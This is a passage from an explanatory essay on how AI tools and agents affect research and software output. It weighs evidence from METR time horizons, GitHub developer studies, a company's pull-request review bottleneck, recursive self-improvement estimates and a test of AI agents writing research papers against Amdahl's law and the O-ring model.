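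Errors in the human times add to the uncertainty. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates that if METR's human times were all off by as much as individual people typically differ, time horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. An error that affected all tasks equally would not change the ratio between the 80 and 50 percent time horizons. Random errors would lower the ratio, because some long tasks would be listed as short, so the agent would seem to fail at short tasks more often than it does.

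A more recent check comes from OpenAI's own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its coding agents complete research tasks without help:

| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Tasks in the second row are about twice as long as those in the first, so if the failure rate were constant, their success rates would be the square of the first row's, or 5 percent in March and 21 percent in October. The agents did considerably better than that. METR's data depart from Ord's rule in the same way, and differences in difficulty could again explain it. In October, the agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code for running finished models. These figures are a company's estimates about its own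 agents, but they cover real research work.

METR's tasks are tidier than most research because they are self-contained and a program can score them. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's acknowledgment that very few of the tasks penalize mistakes. An agent that breaks a program can usually undo the change, but one that orders the wrong chemical or contaminates a sample may not be able to. METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the work as a whole than when automatic tests score it. Time horizons for laboratory work could therefore be much shorter than those for software.

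### What error detection and retries change

An agent that notices and repairs its own mistakes can complete much longer tasks. If the failure rate is constant, repairing half of its mistakes doubles the agent's half-life, and repairing 90 percent multiplies it by ten. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth of time horizons mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use.

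People may still be better than AI at correcting their earlier mistakes. In METR's data, people succeeded on about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. If their failure rate were constant over the course of a task, they would have succeeded on about 6 percent of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20 percent. Ord suggests that better error correction may explain the difference, though he adds that pooling people of different ability would produce a similar pattern.

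If the agent can't find its own mistakes, a person can check its work along the way, and we can estimate how often by combining Ord's constant failure rate with the chaining model. Suppose a task is four half-lives long. If the person checks only at the end, the agent succeeds one time in 16, so the task takes 16 checks on average. If the person checks after every half-life, each part takes two attempts on average, for a total of eight checks. For a task of eight half-lives, the averages are 256 checks and 16. The person makes the fewest checks by checking about every 1.44 half-lives, when the agent gets each part right 37 percent of the time. This assumes that every check takes equally long and finds every mistake, and that the agent's failed attempts cost nothing. If failed attempts are expensive, the person should check more often.

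Retries help much less when the agent fails at the same tasks every time. GPT-5 succeeded at about half of the tasks near its time horizon. If its failures had been independent, ten attempts at each task would have produced at least one success on 99.9 percent of them. But it always failed at about a third of the tasks, so retries could help it complete only about two thirds. A laboratory needs a better agent or a person for the rest.

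METR's programs check whether a retry has worked, but few research stages have such a program, and AI models are not yet reliable judges. In November 2026, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Models remained weaker at judgment than at coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). They were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and when asked to design new evaluations of AI, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful.

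## What happens to research output when AI speeds up some stages

Several studies now measure what happens to a whole process when AI speeds up part of it. Most cover software, because programmers' tools record nearly every step from the first line of code to the finished product. There is less evidence about research itself, but it includes a detailed study of AI agents that tried to carry out whole research projects.

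### How to tell the models apart

Amdahl's law and the O-ring model can both explain why a large improvement in one stage brings a small improvement overall. Under Amdahl's law, the stages that did not speed up still delay the work, though its quality is unchanged. More work may be completed under the O-ring model, but it adds little value if one stage is still done badly.

Suppose a team writes 100 changes to a program each month and its reviewers accept 80 of them. AI then doubles the number of changes to 200, but the reviewers accept only 100. Perhaps they have time to review only 125 and accept four fifths of those, as before. Or perhaps they review all 200 and accept half, because the new changes contain more mistakes. With enough extra reviewers, the team would accept 160 changes in the first case and still only 100 in the second.

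The reviewers could also approve 160 changes without reading them closely. That would double the number of accepted changes, but it might not double the number of sound ones.

| What to measure | If Amdahl's law explains the small gain | If the O-ring model explains it |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting time at stages that did not speed up | Rises | Stays the same |
| Share of work that passes later stages | Stays the same | Falls if later stages catch the mistakes |
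| Average value of a finished product | Stays the same | Falls if mistakes get through |
| Effect of adding people to the slow stages | Large | Small |

Most studies count finished products, which is not enough to distinguish between the two models. A small increase in the count fits both, and a large increase could come with a fall in quality that the count doesn't measure.

### From lines of code to releases

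Programmers write lines of code in files, save related changes together as a *commit*, and submit finished work as a *pull request*. A colleague usually reviews the pull request before merging it into the project. From time to time, the team publishes a new version of the project as a *release*.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measures how AI tools affected these steps for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for hosting software projects. (Demirer also co-developed the model of AI chains.) The paper compares three generations of tools. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, interactive agents edit files while the developer watches, and autonomous agents work on a task independently and submit a pull request.

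The researchers matched each developer who adopted a tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier. Using the earlier year reduced the risk that the comparison developers were also using the tools undetected. The table shows the effect of each generation of tools 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

| Tool | Lines changed | Commits | Pull requests | Projects worked on | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
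| Autocomplete | 228% | 36% | 11% | 14% | 10% |
| Interactive agents | 741% | 109% | 65% | 26% | 20% |
| Autonomous agents | 658% | 34% | 72% | 14% | Not measured |

Summed across the three generations, commits rise by about 180 percent, projects by 50 percent and releases by 30 percent. Comparing 180 with 30 slightly overstates the loss, because autonomous agents contribute to the figure for commits but not to the one for releases. Without agents, commits still rise by about 140 percent, compared with 30 percent for releases.

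A burst of enthusiasm does not explain the gains in coding. Developers who bought GitHub Pro, a subscription without AI features, also became more active, but only for a few weeks. Developers who adopted Docker, a tool for packaging software, still made 23 percent more commits after 30 weeks, compared with 109 percent more for those who adopted interactive agents.

The averages give each developer the same weight. With interactive agents, the least active quarter of developers increased their commits by 217 percent and the most active quarter by 62 percent. The most active developers write most of the code, so total code grew by less than the average increase per developer.

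The figures for releases also include only developers who had published a release in the weeks before adoption. Of the about 17,000 people who adopted Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, 2,800 met this condition. Some of the drop from commits to releases could therefore come from comparing different people. But Demirer and colleagues found a similar drop when they compared developers with similar levels of earlier activity.

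### How strong the bottleneck is

Demirer and colleagues fit these figures with a model in which each step combines the previous step's output with new effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, or θ = −3, which is a stronger bottleneck than the median of −1 from research teams. If a step depends equally on the code it receives and on human effort, an unlimited supply of code raises its output by at most 26 percent, compared with 100 percent if θ were −1. These limits assume that developers don't move any of the time they save to later steps.

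A tool therefore increases final output more if it helps with a late step. Consistent with this, autonomous agents raised pull requests by more than twice as much as commits. They create pull requests themselves, so that part of their effect does not have to pass through a human bottleneck first.

The share of a gain that survives each step provides a further test of how the steps combine. If they combined as a geometric mean (θ = 0) and each depended equally on the one before, every step would pass on the same fraction of the gain, measured in logarithms. With θ below zero, the largest loss should come at the first step after the one the tool speeds up. Autocomplete is the clearest case because it helps only with writing lines. About 35 percent of its gain survives from lines to files, 75 percent from files to commits, 34 percent from commits to pull requests, and over 90 percent from pull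 requests to releases. The large loss at the first step fits a θ below zero, but the equally large loss at pull requests does not fit a single value of θ very well. AI tools also tend to write longer code than people do, so line counts may exaggerate the initial gain.

The study is good evidence that something after the writing stage limits software output. It is weaker evidence for Amdahl's law, because it does not show whether the extra code was waiting for review or was not good enough to release. The number of releases may also be a poor measure of output, since a team that publishes a new version every month can put twice as much into each one without releasing more often.

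App store data give some idea of whether users got more out of the extra code. Since mid-2025, the number of new apps has risen sharply on Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, risen a little on Google Play, and changed little on the download site SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase on any of the four, and a larger share of new apps failed to find even a modest audience.

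Flat total use despite the additional apps is consistent with the O-ring prediction that extra volume adds little when quality is poor. It could also occur if the new apps were excellent, because people have limited time for apps. Demirer and colleagues cannot tell whether the additional apps are bad or whether users have yet to discover them.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines the result using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company paid for AI tools without limits, so the results probably show what is possible in favorable conditions.

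The average active developer made 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. Part of that increase came from changes that affected the whole company. To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after adoption with the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Their preferred estimate is that AI had multiplied output by 1.46 by the end of the period.

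That estimate depends on the method. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, give an average effect after adoption of 14 to 18 percent, and the higher figure is not statistically significant. He and his colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

Developers do not seem to have achieved the doubling by gaming the target. Splitting the same work into more pull requests would have made each one smaller, but the median size rose from 35 lines to 61. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain.

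Review became the bottleneck. The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as before, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them. The share of pull requests that got any human review fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share in which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent. Meanwhile, the share that got an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

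Together, these figures imply that the number of pull requests with a human comment grew by a factor of about 1.7, close to the growth in the number of reviewers. If the company had kept commenting on the same share of pull requests as before, its output could have grown by about that factor instead of 3.1. It avoided this limit by having people check a smaller share of the work. Even so, pull requests labeled as AI-written took about 20 percent longer to get from the first human review to merging than others of similar size.

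This is strong evidence for the kind of waiting that Amdahl's law predicts, though it comes from one company. It also shows how a company can shorten the wait by reviewing work less thoroughly, which may lower quality. Whether quality fell here depends on how many mistakes got past the lighter review.

### What stable merge and revert rates show

He et al. describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it fell from 91 to 85 percent, which means the share of unmerged pull requests rose from 9 to 15 percent. Quality may have fallen somewhat, but the standard for approval may also have changed, which makes the merge rate hard to interpret.

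A *revert* is a pull request that undoes an earlier one. Reverts did not rise as a share of all pull requests, which suggests that AI did not cause a sudden increase in obvious failures. A gradual decline in quality might not show up in this measure, because it includes only the mistakes that somebody notices and decides to undo.

Suppose 5 percent of changes have a serious fault and the team finds and reverts 40 percent of those. The revert rate is 2 percent, and 3 percent of changes have an undetected fault. A team that reviews less closely might well find a smaller share of faults. If the share of changes with faults doubles to 10 percent and the team finds only 20 percent of them, the revert rate is still 2 percent, but 8 percent of changes now have an undetected fault.

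Developers can also correct a mistake with a new fix instead of a revert. By April 2026, the number of bug fixes per developer had grown 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. The researchers could not tell whether those fixes dealt with old problems or new ones created by AI. They found that, in the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. This is mildly reassuring, although a hidden fault may take months to cause trouble and another developer may fix it.

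The study is therefore not evidence for or against the O-ring model. To test the model, researchers would have to follow the code for longer and measure security problems, maintenance costs and usefulness to customers.

AI also raised output more in newer projects, by 44 percent in those started since 2022 and by 12 percent in older ones, a statistically significant difference. Developers on an old project may spend more of their time understanding the existing code, which would leave a smaller share of the work for AI to speed up. But the newer projects also used more modern technology, which could explain the difference equally well. A trial that He and colleagues cite found that AI made experienced open-source developers 19 percent slower, although it tested tools from early 2025.

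Spending on Claude Code rose along with output, from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. Spending per pull request rose more than tenfold. Salaries probably still account for most of the company's costs, but a count of pull requests leaves out the spending on Claude Code.

### What AI companies report about themselves

Anthropic said in June 2026 that its Claude models had written more than 80 percent of the code it merged in May. This self-reported figure measures how much code AI wrote, not how much time it saved. Assuming that writing code takes 40 percent of a research project's time and that AI does 80 percent of that work instantly, the project would take 0.6 + 0.08 = 0.68 of its original time, a speedup of 1.47.

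Other measures of AI's effect on technical work also vary widely. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* collects several of them:

| Measure | Increase |
|---|---|
| Lines of code merged per Anthropic engineer per day, 2024 to mid-2026 | About 8 times |
| Productivity reported in Anthropic's document on its Claude Mythos Preview model | About 4 times |
| Productivity reported in METR's survey of technical workers | 1.4 to 2 times |

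The largest gain is in lines of code, as Amdahl's law would predict. But the figures come from different people, and two of them rely on people's guesses about how long their work would have taken without AI. The figures are therefore weak evidence for either model, and none of them measures how much faster AI itself is improving.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* takes up the question that Tadepalli asked, whether AI can keep AI research accelerating without more people or chips. The condition for this is that the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

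return to research × effect of better AI on research effort × effect of better algorithms on AI > 1

The first number compares how fast algorithms improve with how fast research effort grows. The calculation assumes both triple each year, so the number is ln 3/ln 3 = 1. The third number, estimated from past models, is about 6.5 when AI's capability is measured with an index that Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. The second number therefore has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional point on the index has to make AI research at least about 15 percent more productive.

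Based on how much help AI engineers report getting, the actual figure since coding agents launched is about 9 percent. The product is then about 0.6, so the feedback is too weak to sustain itself. The economists who made the calculation call it very rough and think the feedback has been getting stronger.

The conclusion is sensitive to the first number. The same paper lists one estimate that algorithms improve tenfold each year instead of threefold. If research effort still triples, the required gain falls from 15 percent to about 7 percent, and the estimated 9 percent would be enough. Faster growth in research effort would raise the required gain, because each improvement would have taken more work to find. There are signs of such growth at OpenAI, which said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

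The condition may hold only for a while. Suppose training an AI model involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. As in Amdahl's law, even eliminating that process's computing needs would reduce the total by at most half. Some processes also have natural limits. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls the likely result a "growth spurt", in which progress accelerates until the remaining parts hold it back.

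Companies could settle much of this uncertainty by publishing what they spend on staff, experiments and AI agents, and how many of their technical advances come from AI. The current reports are hard for outsiders to judge. For example, OpenAI said in July 2026 that its GPT-5.6 Sol model had helped train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that the 81-page document describing Sol's abilities and risks does not mention that contribution.

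### AI agents that attempted whole projects

Kirgis and colleagues tested whether AI agents can take a research project from question to paper. They chose two unpublished studies that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One examined the personalities that language models adopt, and the other examined how to detect when the data given to a model for analyzing tables no longer resemble the data it learned from. For each study, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 received the central question, six days, $3,000 for its own running costs, and further credit for experiments. Researchers from the original studies then graded the results as if reviewing for the conference.

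They rejected both papers, giving one 2 points out of 6 and the other 1. The agents did some stages well and others badly:

| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Reviewing earlier work | Impressed both graders |
| Proposing hypotheses | Resembled the original authors' own first ideas |
| Writing code and running experiments | Finished without human help, apart from one bug in the software that ran the agents |
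| Choosing data and experiments | Relied on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets |
| Interpreting results and changing course | Gave up promising ideas after weak tests |
| Writing the paper | Unclear, and over the page limit |

The weak stages undid much of the good work. Each agent began with its most ambitious idea, tested it on too little data, and dropped it when the test failed. It repeated this with the next idea until only the least interesting one was left. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five.

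The agents also made poor use of good advice. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human graders later found, and one agent's own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. David Africa, one of the graders, wrote that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one."

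These results fit the O-ring model much better than Amdahl's law. Both agents stopped with more than half of their $3,000 unspent, and one declared its work complete seven hours before the original deadline. Faster coding or more computing power would therefore have made little difference. The engineering was good, but it could not make up for poorly chosen experiments. The most extreme form of the O-ring model, in which one failure destroys all the value, does not fit, because the graders found a few minor results interesting.

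The agents also did better engineering than expected. Before the experiment, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered the question thought the agents would get stuck on errors they could not fix. The collaborators' median estimate of a paper's chance of earning at least a weak acceptance was 30 percent. Most expected the agents to fail because they lacked creativity and judgment, and the graders criticized the papers for much the same reasons.

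The sample is only two research questions and five runs, two of which were trials with a weaker setting. The fifth run used GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions and failed in much the same way, although it used its whole budget in about two days, leaving little to test its best idea properly. Resources did limit that run, but only because the agent had managed them badly.

The graders might also have been too harsh. They knew that AI had written the papers, and they had spent months answering the same questions in their own way. Some of the study's designers, as they acknowledge, are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. Still, AI reviewers found many of the same faults, and both papers broke the conference's page limit, a fault that does not depend on a grader's opinion.

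The setup may also have made the failures more likely. The agents had to produce a paper and could not report that they had found nothing worth publishing. A bug repeatedly restarted the software, erasing part of the agents' memory. The software restarted 14 times in one run and five in the other, but both papers had similar problems, so the bug was probably not the main cause. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models and more papers.

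If AI reviewers can reliably recognize good research, a laboratory could get around these weaknesses by running many agents and keeping the best paper. The reviewers in the experiment were right to reject these papers, but the experiment included no good papers, so it doesn't show whether the reviewers can recognize quality or would reject almost anything.

### Counting papers and counting progress

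Some companies have tried a simpler test, sending AI-written papers to conferences and counting the acceptances. In 2025, the system AI Scientist-v2 produced three papers for a conference workshop, and one scored high enough for acceptance. Another company reported that a major conference had accepted a paper by its system Zochi, although people helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

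Acceptance is a noisy sign of quality. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, according to Kirgis and colleagues. If the conference had repeated the process, it would have rejected about half of the papers it accepted.

When AI makes papers faster to write, a company can submit many and report only the successes. If a mediocre paper has a 10 percent chance of acceptance, ten such papers have a 65 percent chance of producing at least one acceptance, even though none of them is good.

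Conferences face the same shortage of reviewers as the software company. Submissions have grown so quickly that papers often go to reviewers who are inexperienced or know little about the subject. If AI increases submissions further, the number of published papers could rise while each one gets less scrutiny. Productivity measured by the number of papers would then rise even if knowledge grew no faster.

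Something similar may already have happened with books. Reimers and Waldfogel, cited by Demirer and colleagues, found that language models tripled the number of new books on Amazon between 2022 and 2025, while their average quality fell. That fits the O-ring model, in which quantity doesn't make up for lower quality. But by the strong-link argument, readers may not be worse off if they can find the best new books.
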